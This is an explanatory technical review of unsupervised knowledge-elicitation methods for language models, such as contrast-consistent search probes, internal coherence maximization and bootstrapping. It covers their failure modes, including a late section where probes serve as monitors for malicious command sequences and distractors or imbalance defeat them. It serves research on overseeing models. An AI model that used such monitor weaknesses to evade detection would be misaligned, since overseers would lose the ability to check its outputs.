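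In principle, logic could show which of the probe's two groups contains the false statements. Suppose the probe puts "Penguins can fly" and "Copper is a metal" in different groups. One must be true and the other false, so "Penguins can fly and copper is a metal" must be false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false group. Burns and colleagues describe this method in an appendix but did not use it in their evaluation. It works only if the model handles "and" reliably.

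A supervisor who knows a few of the answers can solve the sign problem more easily, because a majority vote over those questions will usually pick the correct orientation. This assumes that the orientation stays the same on questions nobody can answer. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for this research, avoids the problem with Platt scaling, which converts scores to probabilities and usually relies on labelled examples. The sign problem is therefore only a small obstacle to using CCS, but it matters a lot for how researchers should interpret the scores.

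### Why untrained probes can score 75%

Keeping the better of two orientations raises the chance baseline. For someone who flips a coin for each of n questions, the higher of the two accuracies averages about

½ + 1/√(2πn).

With 400 questions this is only 52%. But *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) tested untrained probes with random weights, and they averaged 75% on some easy datasets.

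Guessing by 400 separate coin flips usually gives an accuracy close to 50%, but a random probe can land much further away because it applies one randomly chosen direction to every question. Suppose the activations for questions with the answer "yes" form one cluster and those for questions with the answer "no" form another. A random direction will often put most of one cluster on one side of zero and most of the other on the opposite side. The probe might then get 75% of the questions right or 75% wrong, with equal probability.

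Over many random probes these results average 50%, the same as guessing. But reversing each probe that scores 25% raises its accuracy to 75%. Choosing the better of two orientations therefore adds an average of 25 points for random probes, compared with 2 points for the coin-flipper. The clusters don't need to be far apart for this to happen. If their centres lie 0.67 standard deviations on either side of zero along the random direction, and the spread is normal, accuracy is Φ(0.67), or about 75%.

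The fair baseline for a trained probe is therefore a set of random probes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used ten million of them to work out which AUROCs could be due to luck. Canavan and colleagues also include random probes.

Collin Burns replied to Roger's post and agreed that future work should use this baseline. He disagreed that CCS beat it by only a modest margin, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors. He also doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets. Roger had tested GPT-J and UnifiedQA, a model with extra training in answering questions, and had used only datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. The high scores of random probes on such data also support one of CCS's main assumptions, that the difference between true and false answers is easy to find.

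### Twenty probes, one answer?

If random directions do well, CCS may be finding one good direction among many. To check, Roger trained a CCS probe, then trained another whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, and continued until he had 20. Average accuracy fell only slightly. When trained on all the datasets, the first probe was right 92% of the time on UnifiedQA and the second 91%.

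Roger concluded that the activations contain many "truth-like" features and that it could be hard to identify the one that corresponds to what the model believes. Burns replied that he had never claimed the direction was unique. He was more interested in whether the probes would give different answers, and thought they probably wouldn't. Many different planes can separate two well-separated clusters in a thousand-dimensional space.

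Two truth probes can be at right angles to each other and still agree on every text. Suppose every true text has the activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1, …, −1), with 20 numbers in each list. A probe that uses only the first number classifies every text correctly, and so does a probe that uses only the second. This gives 20 perfect probes, one for each number, all at right angles to each other.

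Another of Roger's experiments is consistent with this. He averaged the activations for true texts and for false texts, then removed the direction between the two averages. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature, which CCS had located imprecisely.

Accuracy can't show whether a probe has found the model's beliefs, partly because with only two answers, two probes that are both right must agree. Probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time can disagree on at most 17% of the questions. A probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks what people generally say would also agree on nearly all questions with well-known answers. They would disagree on questions that people get wrong, but standard datasets contain few of those. Burns and Roger agreed that nobody knew whether CCS had found the model's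 beliefs, and Burns doubted that the models of the time had beliefs in any deep sense.

### Where the text ends

CCS reads the activations at the last token, which was the answer in nearly all the original experiments. In one exception, the answer was in the middle of the text, and CCS still scored 93.7% on Amazon reviews with DeBERTa. Roger tested other models by adding a few words after the answer. With GPT-J's last layer, adding a full stop made no difference, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate. Supervised probes did as well as before, so the activations still contained the information.

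Taking activations eight layers earlier reduced the problem, and UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that processes the input, did not have it. Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J's last layer keeps mainly the information needed to predict the next word. When the text stops right after an answer, that information may include whether the answer was right. After "Mark for this question:", the next word also depends on other things. Burns called the results helpful and said his team had also found middle layers more robust to misleading prompts.

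Roger also checked whether trained probes met CCS's own conditions on new questions. The loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is what a probe would get by giving every text a probability of 0.4. The probes often rated both answers likely or both unlikely. Their final verdicts were usually right anyway, because the last step only compares the two probabilities. A CCS probe can therefore discriminate well but verify poorly, and anyone who used p⁺ alone to judge whether a statement was true would get worse results than the published accuracies suggest.

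Burns cared more about accuracy than about the loss. He added that performance on unseen questions matters less for CCS than for a supervised method, because CCS needs no labels and a supervisor can therefore train it on the questions that need answering.

### When the pair differs in more than truth

In more recent tests, the accuracy of CCS varied widely. On Llama-2-7b, Schouten and Bloem found accuracies near 100% for simple statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers, but close to chance on two harder datasets. On a third, which covers the logical relationship between two sentences, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the random starting weights.

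The task in COPA, one of the hard datasets, is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. For example, after "The host served dinner to his guests", the options are that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. Schouten and Bloem saw that the strongest direction their method found separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second strongest direction picked the right option 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes.

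Here each pair still had two options and one right answer, but the options also differed in mood. Nothing in CCS favors truth over mood, since *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can minimize CCS's losses. Schouten and Bloem's method can flag this problem by measuring how strongly each direction contrasts the two halves of a pair. When several directions score about equally, the pairs probably differ in more than one way.

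### More than two answers

The rule about probabilities extends naturally to longer lists, because the probabilities of four exclusive answers should also add up to 1. Zancaneli, Hernández and Pfeffer, in *Adapting the Contrast-Consistent Search Method to Multiclass Classification*, a student project at Stanford, tried this on multiple-choice questions. They replaced each contrast pair with a contrast group of four texts, each naming a different letter as the correct option. Their losses for a question with options 1 to k are

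consistency loss = [1 − (p₁ + … + p_k)]²

confidence loss = [−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k)]².

The expression inside the second pair of brackets is the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. Four probabilities of 0.25 give a confidence loss of 1.92, while probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.88. The probe's answer is the option with the highest probability.

Using more than two answer options should remove the sign problem, in which a probe that swaps true and false scores as well as the correct one. Swapping them replaces every probability p with 1 − p. With two answers, the probabilities still add up to 1, but with four answers the total rises from 1 to 3, which the consistency loss penalizes.

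The results were poor, however. With the small model GPT-2, the method averaged 23% on four datasets, where guessing on four options would give 25%. A supervised probe managed only 27%, so these activations contained little for any probe to find. The best result was 36.2%, with a version of DeBERTa on RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese school pupils. (The abstract gives 43.6%, but in the project's tables that figure belongs to the supervised probe.)

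Even 36.2% is probably too high, because the students tried many settings and kept the most accurate. In an earlier experiment with the same model and dataset, using 5,000 examples instead of 1,000 lowered the method's accuracy from 32% to 28%, while the supervised probe improved from 44% to 51%. The students also tried asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option and choosing the one with the most confident "yes", which scored 29.6%. Much stronger models might do better, but the project provides no evidence that CCS stays accurate as the number of answer options grows.

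*A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024), which presents another unsupervised probe, reports that its method and CCS do worse on general multiple-choice tasks than on tasks with only two possible answers. One likely reason is the step that subtracts the averages. "Yes" and "No" appear in every pair, so this step can remove their effect, as it can with the letters A to D. But if the texts end in "Jupiter" and "Saturn" for one question and "copper" and "tin" for the next, subtracting a common average can't remove the effect of the words.

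*How well do truth probes generalise?* tested a partial solution, based on PCA, on Llama-2-13b-chat. For each question, the method subtracts the answers' average activations from each answer's activations. With two answers, this leaves half the difference between their activations, so the method reduces to PCA on contrast pairs, but the same calculation works for any number of answers. It removes whatever the answers share, such as the subject of the question, but not differences in their wording.

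Five of the experiment's 18 datasets allowed more than two answers per question, with a maximum of five. Averaged over all the datasets, this version of PCA did clearly better than PCA on ungrouped activations, but that average doesn't show how well it works on questions with more than two answers. The researcher also used labels to choose the sign and, in some other datasets, to keep only one right answer and one wrong one, neither of which a supervisor could do with four unlabelled answers.

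*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) adapts CCS to rank items, starting with changes to the prompt alone. A version of the sign problem remains, because the probe doesn't identify which end of the ranking is the top.

### From questions to written text

CCS can also be applied to text that isn't a question, as long as someone can construct its opposite. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) applies it to plain statements followed by "Yes" or "No". Schouten and Bloem used four versions of each statement about a city, such as "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Japan", "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Japan". Their method found three directions. One distinguished true statements from false ones, another reflected whether the statement would be true without the "not", and the third reflected whether it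 contained a "not".

Researchers can apply the same procedure to a model's own written work. Canavan and colleagues, for example, take a complete solution to a school mathematics problem, ask whether it is correct, and add "Yes" or "No" as the answer. The solution can be any text, and the procedure, like proposer-critic debate, does not require a rival solution.

Accuracy on this kind of task has been modest. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS reached 67% on solutions to math problems from GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on comparisons of chatbot replies. These figures are for the layer and orientation that gave the highest accuracy. The 53% may be due as much to the question as to the probe, because two chatbot replies can be equally good, in which case neither half of the contrast pair is true. This problem is less likely with math solutions, which are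 usually either correct or incorrect.

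## Labelling a dataset by internal coherence

*Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which does not use activations. It needs a set of unlabelled claims and a pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. ICM searches for true/false labels that the model can predict from one another and that break no simple logical rule. A model then learns the task from these labels as if people had supplied them. On the same mathematics, TruthfulQA and chatbot-reply tasks, ICM beat CCS by 10, 28 and 15 points, respectively.

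### Scoring a set of labels

To test one label, ICM shows the model all the other claims with their labels, then the claim in question, and records the probability the model gives to its label. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the mutual predictability of the dataset D:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims),

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. The full score is

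U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other. The formula includes each pair in both orders, so each contradiction lowers the score by 2 points. The weight α is usually 50.

Suppose the dataset has four claims: 6 + 7 = 13, 6 + 7 = 15, 8 + 3 = 11 and 8 + 3 = 12. They can be labelled true or false in 16 ways. Two different answers to one question can't both be true, and this rule excludes 7 of those labellings. The table shows scores for five of the 16. The probabilities are invented, and are the same for all four labels to keep the arithmetic short.

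| Labels for 13, 15, 11 and 12 | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | Contradictions | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183 |
| All true | 0.80 | −0.89 | 2 | −49 |
| All false | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −45 |

The correct labels score highest because one idea, correct arithmetic, predicts them all. The second row reverses every label, and CCS could not have told it from the first. ICM probably can, because its labels are the words "true" and "false", whose meanings the model has already learned. The full paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, reports that accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately when the search started from labels that were all wrong.

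Giving every claim the same label is a more serious danger, because language models tend to repeat a label they have just seen many times. If this tendency raised the probabilities in the fourth row to 0.95, "all true" would score −14 and beat the correct labels despite its two contradictions. The penalty is too small to prevent this, so the search also repairs contradictions directly. But "all false" would score −10 and has no contradictions to repair, since both answers to a sum can be wrong.

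### The search

Trying every set of labels is impossible for a real dataset, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts by giving random labels to about eight claims. Then it repeatedly draws a claim, labels it, repairs any contradictions, and decides whether to keep the change.

Suppose the claims labelled so far are "6 + 7 = 15" and "8 + 3 = 11", both marked true, and the search draws "6 + 7 = 13". The model assigns "true" a higher probability than "false" for the new claim, which contradicts the label on "6 + 7 = 15". ICM then tries the three permitted combinations for that pair (only 13 is true, only 15 is true, or neither is) and keeps the one with the highest score. The first probably scores highest here, so adding the new claim corrects a bad random label. The search can also draw a claim again later and change its label.

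ICM keeps any change that raises the score. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers it, because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. With the paper's settings, it would have a 61% chance of accepting a 5-point drop at the first step but only a 2% chance at the thousandth.

This process uses no outside information about the right answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the improvement comes from pretraining, which has already taught the model which answers tend to go together. They prove a guarantee for a related score, the joint probability of all the labels, in which each label depends only on those before it. In ICM, however, each label also depends on those after it, so labels can support each other circularly.

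For example, two wrong labels might each have a 10% probability alone but 90% given the other. ICM would score the pair at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while their joint probability is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The correct pair would still score higher under both measures, but by a far smaller margin under ICM's.

### What the rules require

ICM can repair a contradiction by listing the alternatives because each claim has only two possible labels. Contradictions arise because the claims come in groups of competing answers. The researchers had to put their data into this form, so they turned each proposed answer in TruthfulQA, and each proposed solution to a GSM8K problem, into a claim to label true or false. Alpaca is a set of user requests with two replies each. For each pair, one claim said that reply A is more helpful and harmless than reply B, a second claim said the reverse, and exactly one of the two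 had to be true.

With scores from 1 to 7 instead of two labels, a pair would have 49 possible combinations, and it would be hard to say which are contradictory. Two essays on the causes of the First World War can emphasize different causes and both be good, so the rule that different answers can't both be true would be a bad one for essays. A comparison rule would still work, since the first essay can't be both better and worse than the second, but it would rank the essays without showing whether either was accurate.

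The rule can be hard to apply even to short answers. For mathematics, a program can check whether two solutions end in the same number. Some TruthfulQA questions have several correct answers, so a program would have to determine which answers are compatible. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that the original experiment had used the answer key to do this. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if they had the same label in the key, and opposite labels otherwise.

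That leaks information. One question asks for the largest European city that isn't a national capital, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all marked false in the key. A model that knows London is a capital can label all four correctly without knowing anything about Saint Petersburg. The leak probably explains only part of the TruthfulQA result, because accuracy fell only moderately when the researchers removed the consistency rule. Removing it did far more damage on Alpaca, where the search nearly always ended with the same label on everything.

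### How good the labels were

The table shows the test accuracy of Llama 3.1 models trained on different labels. The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks.

| Task | ICM labels | True or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a grade-school problem correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (true) | 75.1% |
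| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (true) | 81.9% |
| Which reply is better? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (true) | 77.0% |

ICM came within about a point of the true labels on all three tasks that had them. On Alpaca it beat labels from crowd workers by 2.5 points. Only one person had labelled each training pair, while the test used the majority verdict of four people, so part of ICM's advantage may come from the carelessness or personal taste of individual labellers.

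The blog task was meant to represent a skill at which models are better than people. Each pair had one post by a man and one by a woman. Five people labelled 100 test pairs and were right 60% of the time, compared with 80% for ICM. A supervisor relying on those people's labels would have failed to use much of the model's ability. The two-option format still helps the model somewhat, since it never has to judge a post on its own.

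The researchers also designed a task that ICM should fail. They paired poems so that exactly one mentioned the sun, and labelled that poem the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, although the rule that one poem in each pair must win held for every pair. That rule limits which sets of labels are possible, but choosing among them requires a concept the model already has, and nothing in its training links good poetry to the sun.

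The researchers also randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the set was only as accurate as ICM's. Models given these labels as examples in the prompt did worse than models given ICM's. This is surprising because random errors were easier to overcome in weak-to-strong training. The difference may arise because ICM's errors match what the model would already predict, so they don't obscure the task as random errors do. A prompt also holds far fewer examples than a training set, so random errors have less chance to average out.

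### From labels to an assistant

All these tasks are classification, but most users want a model to write something. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* argues that a classifier is enough to begin with, because if ICM can label which of two responses is better, those labels can train a reward model, which can then be used to train a system that writes freely.

The researchers tried this with the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet. They built 5,000 comparisons around the claim that one output is "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than another. Hundreds of long conversations don't fit into a single prompt, so they used a different version of ICM. It divides the data into parts, trains the model on the labels of all parts but one, and has the model relabel the part left out. Where labels contradict each other, this version keeps the one the model is most confident about. It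 then repeats the process with the new labels.

They trained one reward model on these labels and another on high-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction-following. A third reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus and used in production at Anthropic, scored the assistants' replies to prompts from RewardBench. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

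This answers the narrow criticism that ICM is useful only for classification, because the assistant wrote its own replies instead of choosing from a list. But every judgement, including the final grade, was a comparison or came from a model trained on comparisons. No person or answer key checked the replies. Like other judges, the scoring model may reward long or confident answers whether or not they are right. All three reward models were built on Claude models, so they probably favour some of the same kinds of answer. The unsupervised assistant also learned faster, up to 2.5 times as fast on chat, which could mean that its reward was clearer or just that high scores were easier to get.

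Another worry is that the assistant fell behind on mathematics and code, where correctness is easiest to define. The researchers suspect that the human labels were especially good there, and their direct test of the reward models supports this. With 5,000 comparisons and Claude 4 Sonnet, human labels gave higher average accuracy than ICM. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most reward models scored near chance, while the one trained on human labels reached 66%.

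An earlier experiment looked more favourable to ICM. In the June 2025 version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60% of its comparisons with a human-supervised counterpart, and its reward model was more accurate (75.0% against 72.2%). The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data, won 92% against the same counterpart. A win or tie in such an experiment is therefore evidence about how two sets of labels compare under equal conditions, and is far from showing that ICM can replace people in building a commercial assistant.

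A stronger test would involve running the assistants' programs, checking their mathematics against known answers, and having experts look for errors and omissions in longer work. People also have to state what they want. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ICM gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves. They suggest writing down principles, using ICM to label which reply follows each principle better, and having people check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

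In theory, coherence can be used with more than two labels. Qiu and colleagues allow each question to have a large set of possible answers, including freely written ones. But their proof counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. This causes no problems when the answers are "true" and "false", but in free text, "Jupiter" and "the largest planet" would count as different answers, and an essay would almost never match the reference.

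### Simpler prompting

ICM takes a lot of computation. The model has to process every labelled claim again each time it scores a set of labels, so the work grows with the square of the number of claims. Labelling 256 claims takes at least 33,000 passes through the model, which took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four powerful processors. They also had trouble reproducing ICM's results. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the batch was finished, and a supervisor without true labels wouldn't know to stop at the peak.

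They therefore used the same datasets to test methods that need less compute. The simplest puts a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This closed between 53% and 93% of the accuracy gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. For Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought accuracy within a point of that reached with correct labels. Random labels can't teach the model which replies are good, so the examples probably help by making the task and the form of the answer clear. The original experiments may also have understated the model's accuracy before ICM, because their prompts ended in a stray space that made the model more likely to predict a number.

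A second method, bootstrapping, has the model label some claims without examples, puts eight of its answers into a new prompt, and uses that prompt to label more. Those labels become the examples for the next round. Bootstrapping combined with the consistency rules recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. Labelling 1,000 claims took about 40 minutes.

These results cast doubt on the claim that ICM works because of mutual predictability. In a comment on the forum post for *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a mentor of the follow-up project reported becoming more sceptical of that claim, and another person who had tried to replicate ICM found that consistency mattered much more. Bootstrapping may still use mutual predictability indirectly, since the model predicts each new label from earlier ones. But if the consistency rules account for much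 of ICM's performance, the results depend more on having groups of competing answers.

Shrivastava and colleagues could apply these rules to the training labels, but applying them to the test would have been unfair. Each question in their GSM8K test set came with one right and one wrong solution, so a rule that only one could be right would have turned judging a solution into choosing between two, which a user with a single solution to check can't do.

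The size of the training set matters too. With about 2,000 examples, the simple unsupervised methods nearly matched fine-tuning on true labels. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained roughly 10 points, while the unsupervised methods gained less, stayed where they were or fell to 50–55%. The researchers suggest that a small set of labels mostly brings out what the model has already learned, while a large one teaches it something new. They had not tested ICM at the larger size.

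Nearly matching true labels on these datasets is therefore, in their view, not a very demanding test. The data were also unusually convenient: the labels were roughly balanced, every claim had a definite answer, and no property was more salient to the model than truth. When Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping on data without these advantages, it was much less reliable.

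## Stress tests with misleading, unbalanced or unanswerable data

In December 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested unsupervised methods on questions they had altered to contain a feature more conspicuous than the truth. One such method, CCS, searches for a probe that gives the two answers in a contrast pair opposite and confident scores. Their paper, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, starts with a proof that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet this criterion.

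### Why the CCS loss cannot single out truth

Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability of h and the "No" text a probability of 1 − h. Its two losses are

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

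The second is 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe's final answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so it achieves a perfect loss by outputting whether the number of letters is even.

The proof shows only that such a probe exists. A linear probe may be unable to count letters from a model's activations, and training might settle on a different probe. But if the loss doesn't favour truth, something else has to lead probes to it. Part of the explanation is that the confidence loss pulls probes towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, an effect Schouten and Bloem measured. On film reviews, probes trained with only that loss had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the direction of greatest variation, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A random direction would score about 0.01 in the model they used. Probes trained with only the consistency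 loss had almost no component along the directions of greatest variation. CCS therefore tends to find salient features, which are properties that account for much of the variation in the activations, and truth may or may not be one of them.

### Inserting a distraction

Farquhar and colleagues first used film reviews, which the methods had to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, with the same word in both texts of each contrast pair. The model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

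CCS, PCA and a simple clustering method classified most reviews correctly, but their accuracy fell to 50% when each prompt ended in "Banana" or "Shed". PCA and clustering then sorted the prompts by that word, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. A supervised probe still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained the right answer.

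The final word's effect doesn't necessarily cancel out, even though both texts in a pair share it. Suppose that, along some direction, the "positive" and "negative" texts are 3 units apart when they end in "Banana" and 1 unit apart when they end in "Shed". Subtracting the group averages removes the average gap of 2 and leaves a gap of 1 for the "Banana" pairs and −1 for the "Shed" pairs, which is the same pattern that truth produces in a balanced dataset.

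*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) remedies this by grouping similar pairs and subtracting the averages within each group. In the example, this would remove the distraction entirely by subtracting the gap of 3 from the "Banana" pairs and the gap of 1 from the "Shed" pairs. With random words in the prompts, CCS averaged 77% accuracy with this method and PCA averaged 81%.

Real datasets often contain people's opinions, though they rarely contain stray words like these. In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her randomly assigned opinion of each review, either positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Flan-T5-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was more resistant but showed a similar pattern when Alice repeated her opinion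 several times.

The probes may have detected something simpler than Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the text. The prompt's wording also encourages the model to agree with Alice. Neither point helps a supervisor who wants to know whether the review itself is positive or negative.

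In the third experiment, the prompt did not include Alice's opinion of the text being classified. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options, and half the texts were about companies. The prompt included examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, answered correctly except when the right answer was "company". Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics. PCA and clustering remained accurate, although Alice's answers also formed visible clusters in the activations.

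The methods were also sensitive to ordinary changes in wording. On TruthfulQA, Chinchilla's results improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. The effect was less systematic in other models. A supervisor without an answer key could not tell which prompt worked best.

Collin Burns had suggested that if a model has only a few features that behave like truth, researchers could get around such problems by finding them all and then working out which one represents what the model itself believes. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A consistent believer in astrology also accepts a claim and rejects its opposite, so adding more rules of logic may not separate that person's beliefs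 from the model's knowledge.

### Distractions that occur naturally

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods, mostly on more realistic data. Besides CCS and PCA, they tried bootstrapping, which puts a model's own earlier answers into its prompt as examples, and easy-to-hard probes, which are trained on labelled examples of an easy task and then applied to a hard one. The easy task was judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. The tests in this table used the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

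| Task in the prompt | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two mathematical solutions is more correct? | A professor's answer, which matches one solution at random | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| The same | Extra punctuation in one solution | Most stayed within 5 points |
| The same | One solution in the past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
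| Is this political statement factually correct? | Whether it is left-wing | Nearly all methods' labels matched political leaning better than correctness |
| Is this comment sexually explicit? | Whether it is toxic | Nearly all methods' labels matched toxicity at least about as well |

The last two rows use real statements and comments with no inserted text. When the prompt asked about political leaning or toxicity instead, the methods gave the requested labels, but asking in plain words for the other task in each dataset did not make them switch. Truth may be especially hard to judge for the political statements, because a small model may not know whether many of them are correct.

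Cluster normalization worked against "Banana" and "Shed", but it made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA when the distraction was the professor's answer.

### How imbalance weakens the signal

Contrast-pair methods have a second weakness, which comes from subtracting the group averages. Suppose a share r of the questions have the answer "yes", and that being true adds t to the activations along some direction while being false subtracts t. A share r of the "Yes" texts are then true, so their average is

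rt − (1 − r)t = (2r − 1)t.

The average of the "No" texts is −(2r − 1)t. Before the subtraction, the "Yes" text minus the "No" text is 2t for a question whose answer is "yes" and −2t for one whose answer is "no". Subtracting the averages takes 2(2r − 1)t from both differences, which leaves

"yes" questions: 2t − 2(2r − 1)t = 4(1 − r)t

"no" questions: −2t − 2(2r − 1)t = −4rt.

The method classifies each question by whether its difference is above or below zero. The last column of the table assumes that the method has found exactly the right direction, but that each difference contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation t.

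| Share of "yes" answers | Difference for "yes" | Difference for "no" | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2t | −2t | 98% |
| 80% | 0.8t | −3.2t | 83% |
| 90% | 0.4t | −3.6t | 69% |
| 100% | 0 | none in the data | 50% |

When 90% of the answers are "yes", the differences for "yes" questions lie so close to zero that noise often pushes them to the wrong side. Answering "yes" to everything would score 90%, far better than the probe.

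Imbalance also makes the truth direction harder to find. The variance of the differences along that direction is 16r(1 − r)t², which falls to 64% of its balanced value when four fifths of the answers are "yes", 36% when nine tenths are, and 0 when all are. If a rival feature has half the variance that truth has in balanced data, PCA would still find truth with four fifths "yes" answers but would find the rival with nine tenths.

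Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, explained the problem with averages and measured its effect by discarding questions with one of the two answers. CCS's performance on film reviews declined considerably once the split between answers reached 80 to 20. The decline was milder on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and became considerable only at 90 to 10. This roughly fits the calculation, in which the signal weakens slowly at first and then quickly. Angsten and Hays were surprised by how well CCS held up on some datasets.

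On the film reviews, AUROC fell along with accuracy, so CCS was probably finding a worse direction as well as putting the dividing line in the wrong place. A misplaced dividing line does not affect AUROC. In the calculation, the gap between "yes" and "no" questions is always 4t, so a probe with the right direction would rank them equally well at any balance short of 100%.

Balancing a dataset usually requires knowing the answers, which an unsupervised method is meant to do without. Comparisons are an exception. If each question asks whether the first of two solutions is better, shuffling their order makes about half the answers "yes", regardless of who wrote the solutions or how good they are. A supervisor with only one solution to each problem can't do this. Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether each plan an AI system proposes would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer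 should nearly always be "no".

### Training sets with few or no bad examples

Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance using single solutions to school mathematics problems. They varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%, then measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above wrong ones in a separate test.

When every training solution was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than after balanced training, as the derivation predicts. When every training solution was wrong, they did about as well as after balanced training, or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. The derivation predicts failure here too, because subtracting the averages should remove truth when all the answers are "no".

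One possible explanation is that the derivation gives every statement the same shift, t, although some wrong solutions may be more obviously wrong than others. Suppose three wrong solutions have shifts of 0.5t, t and 1.5t. Subtracting the averages leaves differences of t, 0 and −t, so the training data still vary along the truth direction. Correct solutions may vary less, since a solution can be slightly or badly wrong but is usually just right. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is correct, the effect will depend on the kinds of mistakes in the data.

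The second test was closer to the work of a security monitor. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands that carried out an ordinary task. Some sequences also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, no method that learned from the training set exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. Performance was already low with balanced data and often fell further with unbalanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a post about the study, attributes the low performance with balanced data partly to salient features such as length.

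The balance of the training set made no difference to the easy-to-hard probe, which never used that set. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained only on statements about numbers reached 0.87 at telling safe commands from malicious ones. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS achieved after balanced training.

Even at 0.87, a human reviewer would have to check many harmless outputs if attacks are rare, as in the earlier example where most flagged outputs were harmless. The dataset may also contain an unintended cue. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could do better than chance by recognizing the weaker model's style.

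### Questions with no right answer

A judge should also be able to indicate uncertainty. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims that depend on values, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for wrong ones, and middling scores for the political claims.

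They measured this with a quantity called relative confidence:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

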